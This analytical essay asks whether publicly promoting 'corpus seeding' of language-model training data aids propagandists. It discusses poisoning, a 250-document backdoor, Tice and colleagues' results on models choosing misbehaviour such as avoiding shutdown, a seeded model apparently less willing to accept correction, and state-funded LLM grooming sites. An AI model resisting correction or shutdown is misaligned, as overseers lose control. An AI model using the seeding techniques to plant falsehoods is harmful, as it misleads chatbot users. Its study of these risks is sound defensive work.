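# Does publicly promoting benevolent training-data seeding help propagandists and poisoners?

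## Writing for future models, and the worry about recommending it

Corpus seeding is publishing text in the hope that AI developers will train language models on it and that this will change the models. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Since about 2024, a few well-known writers and some small advocacy groups have openly practised corpus seeding and urged others to do the same. Most of them want models to be better informed, safer or kinder. Benevolent seeding is seeding with aims like these, as the seeder sees them. Malicious seeding uses the same method to try to make models repeat falsehoods, favour a hidden sponsor or misbehave. An essay that recommends benevolent seeding, or an experiment showing that it works, might therefore also help propagandists.

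### How a web page reaches a chatbot's answer

A sentence on a website can end up in a chatbot's answer through training or through retrieval.

Training starts with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy the pages they find. Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies, supplies a large part of many training sets. According to the blog post *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, two filtered versions of Common Crawl made up 82 percent of the training data for LLaMA, a model that Meta released in 2023, while Wikipedia and the code-sharing site GitHub contributed 4.5 percent each. Before training, developers filter out duplicates and junk, and they can also remove whole subjects. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a blocklist to build a corpus with little discussion of AI, and it caught 9.3 percent of the pretraining data.

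The remaining text goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Tice and colleagues pretrained their models on 500 billion tokens, then added a stage called midtraining, with 50 billion more tokens that included higher-quality text. A pretrained model can continue almost any passage but makes a poor assistant. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) explains that developers usually do this through fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Post-training takes far less text than pretraining, and Tice and colleagues fine-tuned on about 4 billion tokens.

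Retrieval happens after training, when a user asks something. The chatbot searches the web and uses some of the results to write its answer, but its weights don't change. In *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke hopes to reach other engineers by either route, and his advice for both is to write more and keep it where crawlers and search tools can access it.

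The difference between retrieving a page and training on it matters most when somebody wants to undo the page's effect. If a site turns out to publish fabrications, the company that runs the chatbot can block it from the search results, and new answers will stop drawing on it. A retrieved page also tends to leave a link that readers can check. If the model absorbed the text in training, readers have no link to check and the developer has no page to block. The developer can try to train the effect away, or drop the site from the next corpus, which doesn't change the model already in use.

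Tice and colleagues' results give some idea of how well post-training removes the effects of such text. They added machine-written documents about AI systems to the training data, at about 1 percent of the total, and then asked each model to choose between a well-behaved and a misbehaving course of action. A model with no added documents chose misbehaviour 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a model given documents about well-behaved AIs. After identical post-training, and with a standing instruction to be helpful and harmless, the rates were 34 and 9 percent. Documents about misbehaving AIs had a much smaller effect, raising the initial rate from 45 to 51 percent, with no rise on a separate set of questions that the documents had not covered. After post-training, that model misbehaved less often than the one with no added documents, although other ways of adding such text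 did leave a lasting increase. The effects of pretraining text can therefore outlast post-training, but a saboteur could not rely on harmful effects doing so. The added documents also came to about 5 billion tokens, far more than a blogger could write by hand.

Data poisoning, an older term from computer security, means placing text in a model's training data to damage or steer the model. One form installs a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, points out that pretraining data includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone can put text online that might end up in a model's training data. Writers who recommend corpus seeding start from the same fact.

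### Who recommends it, and why

The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* traces serious discussion of the idea to Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist with a devoted following. His *You Should Write More Online* argues that people who keep their work off the public web because they fear exposure or object to AI training are erasing their facts, values and preferences from future models, when a little writing would have preserved them. He would pay to have his site in training corpora, and he uploads code with unusually full documentation so that models become more useful to him. He also argues that timing matters, because developers may come to train models largely on text that earlier models wrote, in which case the first datasets could shape all later ones.

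In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Gwern compared writing to voting. He argued that people outside the leading AI laboratories have almost no other influence on how models turn out, and that a value nobody has expressed online does not exist for a model. His evidence is anecdotal. He reports that current models sometimes adopt a mentor persona called "Gwern", and that they treat the journalist Kevin Roose badly because of his published conversation with Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot. Both men are famous in this field and many other people have written about them, so neither case is much evidence of what an ordinary writer's own pages can do.

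The economist Tyler Cowen took the idea to a much larger audience in January 2025. In his newspaper column *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, he tells anyone who posts online to treat AI systems as part of the audience. Writers can teach the models what they don't know and try to change views they dislike. Even a little persuasion increases a writer's influence, he argues, because more and more people will put their questions to a chatbot. He speculates that models may favour writers who are nice to them, as human scholars tend to cite those who cite them. He also thinks models offer a writer the best available chance of intellectual immortality. By that summer The New Yorker was discussing his announcement, and *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the passage.

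Philosophers have since had the same argument. Daily Nous' *Influential Ideas in an AI Era* (2026) quotes Craig Warmke, who finds it hard to understand an academic who would take a $100 cheque over influence on widely used models. In the comments, Richard Chappell agrees, arguing that even someone who wishes language models did not exist has reason to prefer good ones to bad ones while they do. Andrew Richmond doubts that writing for models does anything. He says Cowen influences models because huge numbers of people cite and dispute him, and that Cowen's own writing is only a small part of that text. If Richmond is right, the advice to write for models is of little use to well-meaning writers or to liars, unless the liars can also fake large numbers of people discussing them.

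The advice also works for any cause. In *Public Blog Posts Are Training Data* (2026), a software developer says he wants AI coding assistants to recommend his own design patterns. He thinks a post with 10,000 readers could reach every developer who uses a given model. His stated aim is to get his patterns in front of "the model that convinces people," not to convince human readers.

Some projects go further and produce text in bulk. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Aaron Silverbook feared that stories about treacherous machines teach models to be treacherous, and named one of Gwern's stories as an example. He guessed that the training data of the time held about 700 million words of fiction in which an AI misbehaves and 300 million in which it behaves well. A model could write a 100,000-word novel for a few dollars, so about $7,000 would double the well-behaved share.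 A grants programme run through the blog Astral Codex Ten funded him, and his progress report announced 5,000 machine-written novels, most of them retelling existing plots with a loyal AI companion added. Readers of the blog had suggested about 200 plots. He released the novels as an open dataset, and a research group, Geodesic, agreed to test a follow-up corpus. He did not expect that test to succeed but thought it cheap enough to try.

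Animal advocates have used Wikipedia instead. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to articles about restaurants, supermarkets and politicians. They fine-tuned a small model on 236 passages, half from the edits and half from unrelated Wikipedia text, and estimated how much each passage affected the model's predictions on questions about animal welfare. In all five runs, the ten most influential passages came from the edits. They conclude that editing is one of the cheapest interventions open to advocates, and that the effect in the largest commercial models would be only two to five times weaker. I do not think the evidence supports this, because the comparison counts the tokens in a small model's original pretraining, whereas the measured effect came from fine-tuning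 on a set of passages in which the edits made up half. They acknowledge that they measured predictions, not what a chatbot tells its users.

### The worry in six claims

Nobody seems to have published the full case that this kind of advocacy helps manipulators, but several writers have published parts of it. *I'm worried about adversarial training data* warns that planting a fact in a model may take no more than posting it publicly, and predicts a new kind of spam aimed at models. Its author published the general idea but held back some working attack prompts, because the work of writing them might deter imitators. Goedecke expects that writers and AI companies could end up in a contest like the one between search-engine optimisers and Google. Brazilek and colleagues cite the research on data poisoning and distinguish their own subject from it because the Wikipedia edits are factual and follow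 the site's rules. The edits are more honest than poisoning but enter the model by the same route, and Brazilek and colleagues do not discuss who else might use the finding.

The following chain is therefore a reconstruction. It puts the partial statements together with the steps they leave out.

1. The advice teaches manipulators something they lacked, either the idea or the means of carrying it out.
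2. Open advocacy makes the practice look acceptable, so people who would have held back go ahead.
3. The manipulators were not already doing it.
4. A small amount of text is enough to change a model.
5. That text gets past developers' filters and survives later training.
6. Defenders gain less from the publication than attackers do.

Some notation shows how much depends on each claim. Let $A$ be the number of serious attempts at malicious seeding, $p$ the chance that an attempt changes a model in public use, and $h$ the harm when it does. Promotion can bring in newcomers, which raises $A$ by $\Delta A$, or improve the technique of manipulators generally, which raises $p$ by $\Delta p$. For small changes the added harm is roughly

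$$h\,(p\,\Delta A + A\,\Delta p).$$

The worry holds if that sum is larger than the harm the same publication helps defenders to prevent.

Promoting seeding could help manipulators by teaching them something new or by making the practice seem more acceptable. Advice that contains nothing new might still embolden a manipulator, and one who never cared about approval might still learn from it. The worry holds only if at least one of these effects occurs, because otherwise $\Delta A$ and $\Delta p$ are both zero. There is at least a hint that advocacy creates demand for technique. After hearing Cowen's appeal, Freedman (2025) asked an online forum for tips on becoming more visible to AI systems, in *How to influence AGI?* (artificial general intelligence). Freedman's motive was plainly innocent, but a propagandist could read the same replies.

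The worry partly survives even if manipulators were already at work. If every capable propagandist was seeding before Gwern or Cowen wrote about it, promotion recruits nobody and can do harm only by improving the technique of existing manipulators. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, is the obvious case to check. Brazilek and colleagues also mention state-backed takeovers of whole Wikipedia language editions as an established practice. Commercial motives count too, and The American Scholar describes public-relations firms developing a style of writing meant for chatbots.

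Who can influence a model depends on how much text it takes. One experiment installed a backdoor with 250 documents, which one person could produce, but changing a model's general outlook may take something closer to the billions of tokens that Tice and colleagues used. A government can pay for that much text, so the worry about governments does not depend on the 250-document result. Silverbook's prices suggest that an individual can now afford a good deal of text too, but getting it onto pages that crawlers visit and filters keep is harder than generating it. Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* expresses doubt that a single essay would count for much even if it got through.

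The worry depends on planted text surviving both filtering and post-training. If either reliably stops it, $p$ is close to zero, and it makes no difference how many manipulators read the advice. Manipulators could still try to get their pages into a chatbot's search results. But search-engine optimisers knew how to raise pages in the rankings long before anyone recommended writing for models, so the advocates are responsible for little of that harm.

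The worry that promoting benevolent seeding helps propagandists is a reason to keep quiet only if publicity helps attackers more than defenders. Publication could give propagandists real help and still be worthwhile if it led developers to close this route into training data sooner. The comparison also leaves out any good that benevolent seeding does by itself. Advocates can count that good in their favor if Chappell is right that better training text makes better models, but it is small if Richmond is right that one writer's text hardly matters.

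## What published guidance on seeding teaches a manipulator

A propagandist who reads Gwern or Cowen learns only that developers may train a model on whatever he publishes, which anyone who knows roughly how language models work could have figured out unaided. Later work is more specific. It includes experiments showing that added text changes a model, advice on how to word the text and where to put it, and tools for measuring the effect. The experiments might attract newcomers who had doubted that seeding was worth the effort, and the advice and tools could help people who were already trying.

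Most of the detail comes from two small groups. Geodesic, which agreed to test Silverbook's stories, ran the experiments reported by Tice and colleagues. The other, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, wants models to take animal suffering into account.

### Proof that added text changes a model

Of all this work, only Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch and tried to make some behave better and others worse. The team wrote 4,174 short scenarios, each offering an AI one well-behaved action and one misbehaving action that would be useful to it, such as avoiding shutdown. Other language models wrote thousands of documents for each of 2,671 scenarios, about half showing an AI that chose well and half showing one that chose badly. The remaining scenarios had no matching documents, so the team could use them to test whether any effect spread to cases the documents didn't cover.

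Besides adding the documents throughout training, the team tried adding them only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage at the end, using about a tenth as much synthetic text. For scenarios that had matching documents, the table gives the percentage in which each model chose to misbehave. The last column shows the results when the models were also given a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

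| Added documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 34 |
| Well-behaved AIs, throughout | 9 | 9 |
| Well-behaved AIs, midtraining only | 6 | 14 |
| Well-behaved AIs, final stage only | 1 | 9 |
| Misbehaving AIs, throughout | 51 | 21 |
| Misbehaving AIs, midtraining only | 67 | 42 |
| Misbehaving AIs, final stage only | 74 | 43 |

Late exposure to bad examples therefore had a large effect, even on scenarios without matching documents. On those scenarios, misbehaviour before post-training rose from 40 to 68 percent. Post-training removed most of the increase but left these models about nine percentage points worse than the one with no added documents. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the models are small by commercial standards.

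This is less useful to a saboteur than it looks. In the final stage, half of the last billion tokens were synthetic documents, and only a developer can decide what a model is trained on last. Someone who publishes web pages can't control when a model is trained on them or what other data surrounds them. Their text will most likely end up in the general pretraining data, where bad examples had the weakest effect. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may even make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

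Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, worked at a scale closer to what an individual could afford. They started with a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion weights that could already answer questions. They trained one copy on about 2,500 machine-written documents favourable to animals, and another on a similar number of questions and answers on the same theme. To compare the copies, they built ANIMA, a benchmark of 26 open questions, such as how a city might relocate a colony of foxes from a park. Another language model marks each answer against criteria such as whether it considers the animals' interests and offers less harmful alternatives.

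The copy trained on documents scored 77 percent and the other scored 40. The team then trained both on ordinary questions and answers unrelated to animals. After 2,500 of these, the scores were 48 and 42, and after 5,000 both were about 52, with no significant difference. Commercial post-training is much longer. Even the academic version Tice and colleagues used contained more than 2 million conversations.

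The paper is inconsistent about how durable the change is. Its abstract reports that the advantage disappears and that values taught this way may need deliberate protection, but its list of contributions says that 2,700 documents produce robust gains that survive conventional fine-tuning. A separate test, in which the control model was trained on documents about urban density prepared in the same way, gives some support to the stronger claim. After further training on 5,000 unrelated questions and answers, the animal model still scored 56 percent on ANIMA, against 45 for the control. So the advantage of documents over questions and answers disappeared, but some effect of the subject matter seems to have remained. The original gap of 37 points is also hard to interpret, because the copy trained on documents learned from about 27 times as many tokens.

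The Wikipedia study by Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck tested the 125 animal-welfare edits in three ways. In one test, the team ranked 236 passages by their influence on a fine-tuned model. In another, they matched 36 of the edits with other sections of the same articles and compared these passages with 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 other questions about the same companies and people. They calculated how training on each passage and each question would shift the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then looked for the passages whose shifts were most similar to each question's. The edits made up 68 percent of the five closest passages for the animal-welfare questions and about half for the other questions, which is the share expected by chance.

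Their third test compared two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one fine-tuned on the edits and the other on unrelated Wikipedia text. It measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On animal-welfare text, the copy trained on the edits scored 8.4, compared with 11.9 for the original model. The other copy improved by a similar margin on text like its own training data, from 15.5 to 11.4. Both results show that fine-tuning makes a model better at predicting text similar to what it was trained on.

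The team's estimate that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in the largest commercial models rests on an argument. They start from a dilution of 15 to 30 times by the volume of other text, then reduce it, partly because developers give Wikipedia extra weight and partly because news reports and press releases carry the same facts. The second reason also weakens their case, since a model trained on text that repeats the same facts all over the web would probably learn them without the edit. Someone planting a false claim would have no such supporting coverage unless they faked that too.

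All these teams put their text directly into the training data. None of them tested whether a developer's next model would pick up a page they had published. A propagandist can learn from them that text matters once a developer trains on it, but he also needs to know whether a developer will train on what he publishes.

### Advice on wording

Brazilek and Tidmarsh's organisation has also issued a guide for animal advocates whose writing may end up as training data. It is based on 1,000 pairs of very short passages about animals. The passages in each pair describe the same situation but differ in one of ten features of style, such as emotional language or hedging. The team fine-tuned two small models on sets of 100 passages that either had a given feature or lacked it. They then presented 50 questions, each with a pro-animal answer and an opposing one, and measured which answer the model assigned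 a higher probability.

Seven features moved the models towards the pro-animal answers, two moved them away, and one made no clear difference. On the larger of the two models, only four of the seven helpful features had a statistically significant effect. On the smaller one, only three features left the model more favourable to animals than it had been before fine-tuning. With most of the others, the recommended style still made the model less favourable, but by less than the alternative did. According to the guide, this happened because the training text was narrow and displaced some of what the model had learned from a much wider range of sources.

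The guide also reports two methods that failed. The first was perplexity, the measure used in the Wikipedia study's third test. Two features seemed to affect it strongly, but the passages with those features contained more animal-welfare vocabulary, and the effects vanished once the team corrected for that. The Wikipedia edits may likewise have made a model more familiar with the language of animal welfare without changing its attitude to animals. The second failed method was the one used to rank the 236 Wikipedia passages, which gave unstable results when passages differed only in style. It had worked earlier because it compared passages on completely different subjects.

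The ten features are ordinary rhetoric that a campaigner for any cause could use, but the team tested them only in text about animals and scored answers for sympathy towards animals. The same features would probably strengthen hostile propaganda, though nobody in this group has tested that. The advice is also of fairly little help to a manipulator because it concerns small models fine-tuned on tiny collections of text.

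Form seems to matter as well as style. Tice and colleagues thank Silverbook for stories they used in their experiments. One of their collections, which closely resembles his novels, contains 5,219 public-domain tales rewritten to include a friendly AI, about 880 million tokens in total. The stories did much worse than plain documents describing what an AI did in a specific high-stakes situation. The stories may devote too many words to plot and scenery, or a small model may be unable to apply a lesson from Huckleberry Finn's AI companion to a question about avoiding shutdown. The plain documents also resembled the test scenarios, which may account for much of their success. The result is useful to a saboteur too, because it suggests that mass-producing novels about treacherous machines would waste money.

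Brazilek and Tidmarsh add two findings that would interest anyone who generates text in bulk. One way of framing the animal documents worked noticeably better than the others they compared. They also had three commercial models write documents to the same template, and the choice of model made a difference of eight or nine points on ANIMA.

Their documents also show why such research is less useful to an honest seeder than to a dishonest one. The researchers told the generating model to use an authoritative tone and realistic statistics, and the paper describes no step for checking the results. The sample documents attribute precise, apparently invented findings to real institutions. That does little harm inside an experiment, but an advocate who put the same documents on the web would be spreading disinformation, even if for a good cause. A propagandist would not object to doing that. The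 Wikipedia volunteers work under stricter rules, since they add facts with sources that other editors can check.

### Where to put text, and how to tell whether it worked

Gwern and Goedecke's advice on placement is essentially to keep work on the open web. The Wikipedia study is more specific. It recommends Wikipedia, which counts for more than most sites because developers give it two to five times its natural weight in several well-known training collections, and a model may train on the same article more than once. The team thinks a few hundred well-placed edits, which a small group of volunteers could make, would strengthen the effect.

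Little of this was secret. The weights come from public descriptions of training collections, which a state propaganda agency can read as easily as an animal advocate. The study adds emphasis and a worked example of a modest campaign. Placement advice also depends more than other kinds on who follows it. Wikipedia's rules favour true, well-sourced statements over fabrications, but protect less against selective truth. A company could commission accurate, well-sourced additions about its competitors' failings and none about its own, and each edit would look much like the ones in the study.

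Any seeder will find it hard to measure his effect. He can ask a new chatbot about his subject, but a favourable answer doesn't show whether his page contributed to it. The attribution methods in the Wikipedia study are meant to determine that. They require the model's weights and the suspected text, so an outsider can use them on openly released models but not on most commercial ones. Developers can use them on their own models, and could in principle trace a strange answer back to the pages that influenced it.

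ANIMA, by contrast, is public and works on any model that can answer questions. It has no direct use for someone spreading lies about an election. He could copy its design, which uses a list of questions and a second model to mark the answers, but he could probably have thought of that himself. The scores also need careful reading, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh have not yet checked the automatic marking against human experts, and because ANIMA partly measures whether a model can answer questions at all. One Llama model that had never learned to answer questions scored 10 percent, then rose to between 17 and 20 percent after general training unrelated to animals.

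### Does seeding work equally well for any cause?

The mechanism behind seeding should also work for a manipulator, because the calculation that adjusts a model's weights takes no account of whether the text is true or why somebody wrote it. In the Wikipedia study, the unrelated passages, which promoted no cause, improved prediction about as much as the animal-welfare edits did. Models can also learn falsehoods. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained models on documents about fictional facts. The models came to treat those facts as true if they were remotely plausible, and more capable models were no more resistant.

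However, results depend on what else the model learns. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, good and bad examples had very different effects even though the team had prepared them in the same way. One reason may be that post-training rewards helpful and harmless behaviour, which reinforces the good examples and counteracts the bad ones. If so, the developer's post-training helps an advocate who wants models to be kind and hinders a saboteur who wants them to scheme.

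That offers only limited reassurance about propaganda. Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose animal welfare partly because developers pay it little attention in post-training. They argue that later training creates no particular pressure to erase a value that doesn't conflict with it. Post-training is also unlikely to contradict a false story about an obscure foreign official, so such a lie might last longer than a general tendency to misbehave. However, their own results show that even unrelated training wears away much of what a model has learned. A lie about a famous event would also have to compete with the many accurate accounts the model has read.

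Seeding can also affect traits that the seeded documents never mention. The animal documents did not mention people, yet the model trained on them scored significantly higher on questions about compassion towards humans than the one trained on urban-density documents. It also seemed to defer less to users and to be more suspicious of offers to alter its values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh interpret this as the model becoming less willing to accept correction, though a standard test of that trait on another model showed no change. They leave open whether such a shift would be good or bad. A well-meaning seeder could therefore do some harm even if no propagandist is involved.

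The claim that seeding works the same for any cause is therefore right about the training process, but a manipulator who copies the advocates' method can't assume he will get their results.

### How far the dual-use argument carries over

The fullest published argument that good and bad actors share such tools is about a related subject, alignment methods, which developers use to make models behave as intended. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) argues that these methods are dual-use, meaning that they can serve harmful purposes as well as good ones. The paper won the Outstanding Position Paper Award at ICML, a major machine-learning conference (LMU Munich, *ICML 2026*, 2026).

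Alignment usually means making an AI system act in line with human intentions and values, but the techniques don't determine whose values those are. The training that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre. Ball and Hackemann give real cases of this in the selection of pretraining text, in post-training, and in the controls that operate while a model is in use. Chinese companies filter politically sensitive material out of their training data. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok moved towards his political views, apparently because of changes to the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation.

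Ball and Hackemann's premise that alignment tools have no built-in purpose applies equally to public seeding, but their argument about who can misuse those tools does not. They are concerned with governments and the companies that train large models. They largely set aside even firms that fine-tune other people's models, because those firms have fewer resources and less reach. A censor inside a developer, or with legal power over one, can apply a published technique to the whole model, test the result and try again. Someone who can only publish web pages has none of that control, so better alignment research helps the censor much more than better seeding advice helps the web publisher.

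Seeding, however, removes one of the barriers they describe. They rate changes to pretraining data as the deepest form of control but also the most difficult, because making them requires access to the training system, great expertise and enormous computing power. Putting up a web page requires none of these. Many more people can therefore try to influence pretraining, though with far less certainty about the result.

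In one passage of the paper, Ball and Hackemann note that whoever filters or manipulates public text can influence other developers' models without their knowledge. They cite studies in which Western models censored themselves when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, and they attribute this to the Chinese government's influence over the available text. This is good evidence that a state can affect foreign models through the web. But that government has power over much of what people can publish in the language, and essays recommending that people write for AI played no part in the result. An individual or a small agency could not expect the same effect from adding some pages.

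Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research halted because of its dual uses, since they think models without safeguards would do serious harm. They ask for outside audits, better tests for suppressed information, competition between developers and more candour from researchers. This defence applies only partly to promoting seeding, because developers could add good training text themselves without anyone urging the public to seed the web.

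### What the researchers say about misuse

Ball and Hackemann complain that researchers' statements about the effects of their work tend to be superficial and to dwell on the benefits. The writing on seeding largely fits that description. Tice and colleagues say the most. They accept that their method could make models worse, but call that effect modest and argue that someone who wanted a misaligned model could produce one more simply. A rise from 45 to 51 percent is modest, but the rise to 74 percent that they report in an appendix hardly is. The simpler methods are open to people who control a model and can fine-tune it, but not to a propagandist who wants to change somebody else's model.

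Neither the Wikipedia study nor the guide to wording discusses who else could use the findings. Brazilek and Tidmarsh address the subject in two sentences in their acknowledgments. They say that techniques for instilling good values can also instil bad ones, and they call for audits of pretraining data and open disclosure of attempts to shape it.

In an appendix, Brazilek and Tidmarsh also answer objections, all of them about whether the method works. Models might recognise the documents as synthetic and ignore them, for example, or later fine-tuning might erase the effect. Another objection is that so little text could never influence a large commercial model. They reply by citing the experiment that installed a backdoor with a few hundred documents, which they take as a sign that small amounts of text can matter in models of any size. They concede that a general value such as compassion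 may need more text.

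## Whether open advocacy makes seeding acceptable and invites competition

Openly advocating corpus seeding might help manipulators by making the practice respectable, even if it teaches them nothing. Now that Cowen has told newspaper readers to write with AI systems in mind, a government contractor who seeds text can say he is only following the same advice. Advocacy might also lead supporters of so many causes to seed text that the outcome depends on who publishes the most.

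### The same justification for any campaign

In *Public Blog Posts Are Training Data*, a software developer argues that his writing for future models isn't manipulative, because he believes what he publishes and uses the methods he describes. If he stayed silent, he says, models would learn from large technology companies, academics with agendas and content farms. He adds that everyone whose writing ends up in training data influences models, and that he merely does it knowingly.

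Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, defends his work in similar terms. His firm, Clock Tower X, runs websites for the Israeli government under a contract that promises "GPT framing results on GPT conversations", which apparently means influencing what chatbots tell their users. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* identified 11 of these sites, with hundreds of pages of articles favourable to Israel and to the war in Iran. Parscale told the newspaper that he had disclosed everything the law requires and was correcting Iranian falsehoods. He called getting accurate information into AI systems "ethical and critical" because those systems now shape public understanding.

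According to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025), Parscale registered as a foreign agent in September 2025. That was eight months after Cowen's column, so he could have read it, but the resemblance doesn't show that he borrowed anything. The contract also includes monthly search-engine optimisation campaigns, which suggests the idea came from marketing. Propagandists claimed to be setting the record straight long before chatbots existed. At most, the essays give people running such a campaign a flattering comparison to use when challenged, and Parscale ran his without using it.

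Not all respected writers approve of seeding. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, runs the grants programme that funded Silverbook's novels, but the thought of moving a model towards his own values gives him the creeps. He distinguishes the ground rules that let people with different aims live together, such as freedom and fairness, from the aims themselves. He thinks a model would need the ground rules before it cared what humans want, and that he has no right to impose his aims on other people. This objection applies to well-meaning seeders as much as to propagandists. A man with good connections at AI companies once told him of a plan to train models on hundreds of great works of literature and ethics. Alexander argued against the plan for half an hour, then couldn't think of a book when the man invited him to recommend one.

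### What happens if every cause seeds

Alexander also gives a reason to think that a general rush into seeding would favour whoever can flood the web. If a model's opinion on religion were a weighted average of all the text in its corpus, a good argument he wrote for atheism would have little effect against several thousand years of religious writing. A few people would copy Silverbook and publish 5,000 novels on their theme, and everyone else would be irrelevant.

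A simple model from the economics of contests makes the disadvantage of honest writers more precise. Suppose that two sides care equally about the outcome, that each gains influence in proportion to its share of the new text, and that each keeps adding pages until another page costs more than the influence is worth. If an honest page costs $c_h$ and a fabricated one costs $c_f$, the honest side ends up with a share of

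$$\frac{c_f}{c_h + c_f}.$$

If checking facts makes an honest page ten times as expensive, the honest share is one eleventh. Honest writers do better if they care more about the outcome than their opponents do, or if they would have written the pages anyway, as many bloggers would.

The formula leaves out existing text, which makes up most of the average for a well-covered subject. In August 2026 a website calling itself the Hanover Institute for Public Policy published 124 reports in nine days, totalling more than 560,000 words. Attack of the Fanboy's *Fake US thinktank website funded by Israel*, which summarises a Guardian investigation, reports that no such think tank exists and that a New York production company registered the site as material distributed for the Israeli government. At that pace, the site would need well over a century to produce the 5 billion tokens that Tice and colleagues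 added to a small model's training data. The site has a better chance on narrow questions that few others have written about.

Alexander doubts that the averaging account is right. He expects companies to train their models to be neutral on religion, because the subject is too sensitive to leave to the corpus. Training for other traits might also shift models' religious opinions, as he thinks helpfulness training already pulls them towards Buddhism. If he is right, the same training would also weaken malicious campaigns on famous controversies, but it would protect obscure subjects much less.

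For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on data voids, topics with so little reliable coverage that poor sources dominate. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of 128 answers. The test concerned retrieval, so it doesn't show what the models had absorbed in training. But their post-training evidently hadn't stopped them from repeating such claims when they could find no other sources.

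Alexander also considers a model that might reason about the question so far beyond his essay that the essay added nothing. Such a model would presumably be hard to fool with a bad argument too, but reasoning alone can't correct a report of an invented event in a place that no reporter visited.

He is more hopeful about teaching models facts. When he asks GPT about a subject he has reviewed, it sometimes refers him to his own old posts, and he would be pleased if it sent the next thousand people there too. He expects this to last only a few years, until models can review the evidence as well as he can. So few people have covered subjects like these that one writer, honest or not, can have influence without writing much. The argument from volume is therefore weakest here, and advocates of benevolent seeding have their best reply, which is that a manipulator gains most where honest writers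 stay away. Honest writers may already be staying away. According to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), the public-affairs firm Dewey Square Group found that sites with very low factual standards had made themselves easier for AI tools to read than highly factual sites had.

### Telling advocacy from propaganda

The legitimacy argument would be much weaker if anyone could easily tell a benevolent campaign from a malicious one. People who defend their own seeding usually say that the content is true, its authorship is open, its volume is modest or it follows the host site's rules. Comparing the Pro-Animal Wikipedians with the Israeli-funded sites is a useful way to try out these tests.

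The volunteers do better on truth, since other editors can check their sources. The Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a Clock Tower X article asserting that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations, and another casting doubt on the killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl. But Parscale also claims to publish facts, and settling the matter would require checking hundreds of articles. Looking for citations is not a reliable substitute, because the Hanover Institute's reports are full of references to the United Nations and Amnesty International, yet a researcher at the Quincy Institute found that much of the text makes no sense when read closely.

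The truth test also allows additions that are accurate but selective. Under Wikipedia's policy on what Wikipedia is not, being true or useful isn't enough for information to be included, and editors must give each fact appropriate weight. A series of accurate additions about supermarkets' treatment of animals could leave the articles lopsided. The volunteers' defenders reply that the articles were already lopsided because they left the subject out.

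On paper, Parscale's sites are labeled more clearly than the volunteers' Wikipedia edits. Each site carries a notice at the bottom that it distributes material for the State of Israel, as American law requires. The volunteers' group is public, but a reader of a Wikipedia article can't easily tell which sentences came from it. One of the group's defenders, commenting on the forum post *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, praised the passages about animal abuse in an article on a British food-certification scheme, then admitted to not knowing whether the group had written them.

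The label does little to inform people who rely on a chatbot. When Drop Site asked Perplexity, an AI search service, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, it answered "Yes". Its top source was Allyvia, one of Parscale's sites. Users would have had to open the page and scroll down to learn who paid for it. Disclosure on the page is therefore a weak defence of any seeding, even benevolent seeding, because most of the people the seeder hopes to influence won't see it.

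A limit on volume would catch some propagandists and spare the volunteers, but it would catch Silverbook before Parscale. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, coined the term LLM grooming for mass-producing and duplicating false narratives to manipulate what chatbots say. Its *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* uses the Pravda network as its main example. That network publishes more than 3 million articles a year, whereas the volunteers had made 125 edits. But at the length Silverbook had costed, 5,000 novels would total 500 million words, nearly 900 times what the Hanover Institute published in its nine days. A small number of edits also does not necessarily mean little influence, since developers give Wikipedia extra weight.

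The host site's rules are the biggest problem for the volunteers. Wikipedia's policy prohibits advocacy, propaganda and recruitment of any kind, and it directs people who promote causes, even noncommercial ones, elsewhere. Articles may still describe a controversy neutrally, so a well-sourced sentence about battery cages can be acceptable whatever its author's motives. Under Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline, a conflict arises from an editor's roles and relationships, not from strong beliefs, so people involved in a campaign may have one when they edit articles in the same area. Wikipedia expects such editors to disclose the connection and strongly discourages them from changing the affected articles directly, but they can propose changes on an article's discussion page.

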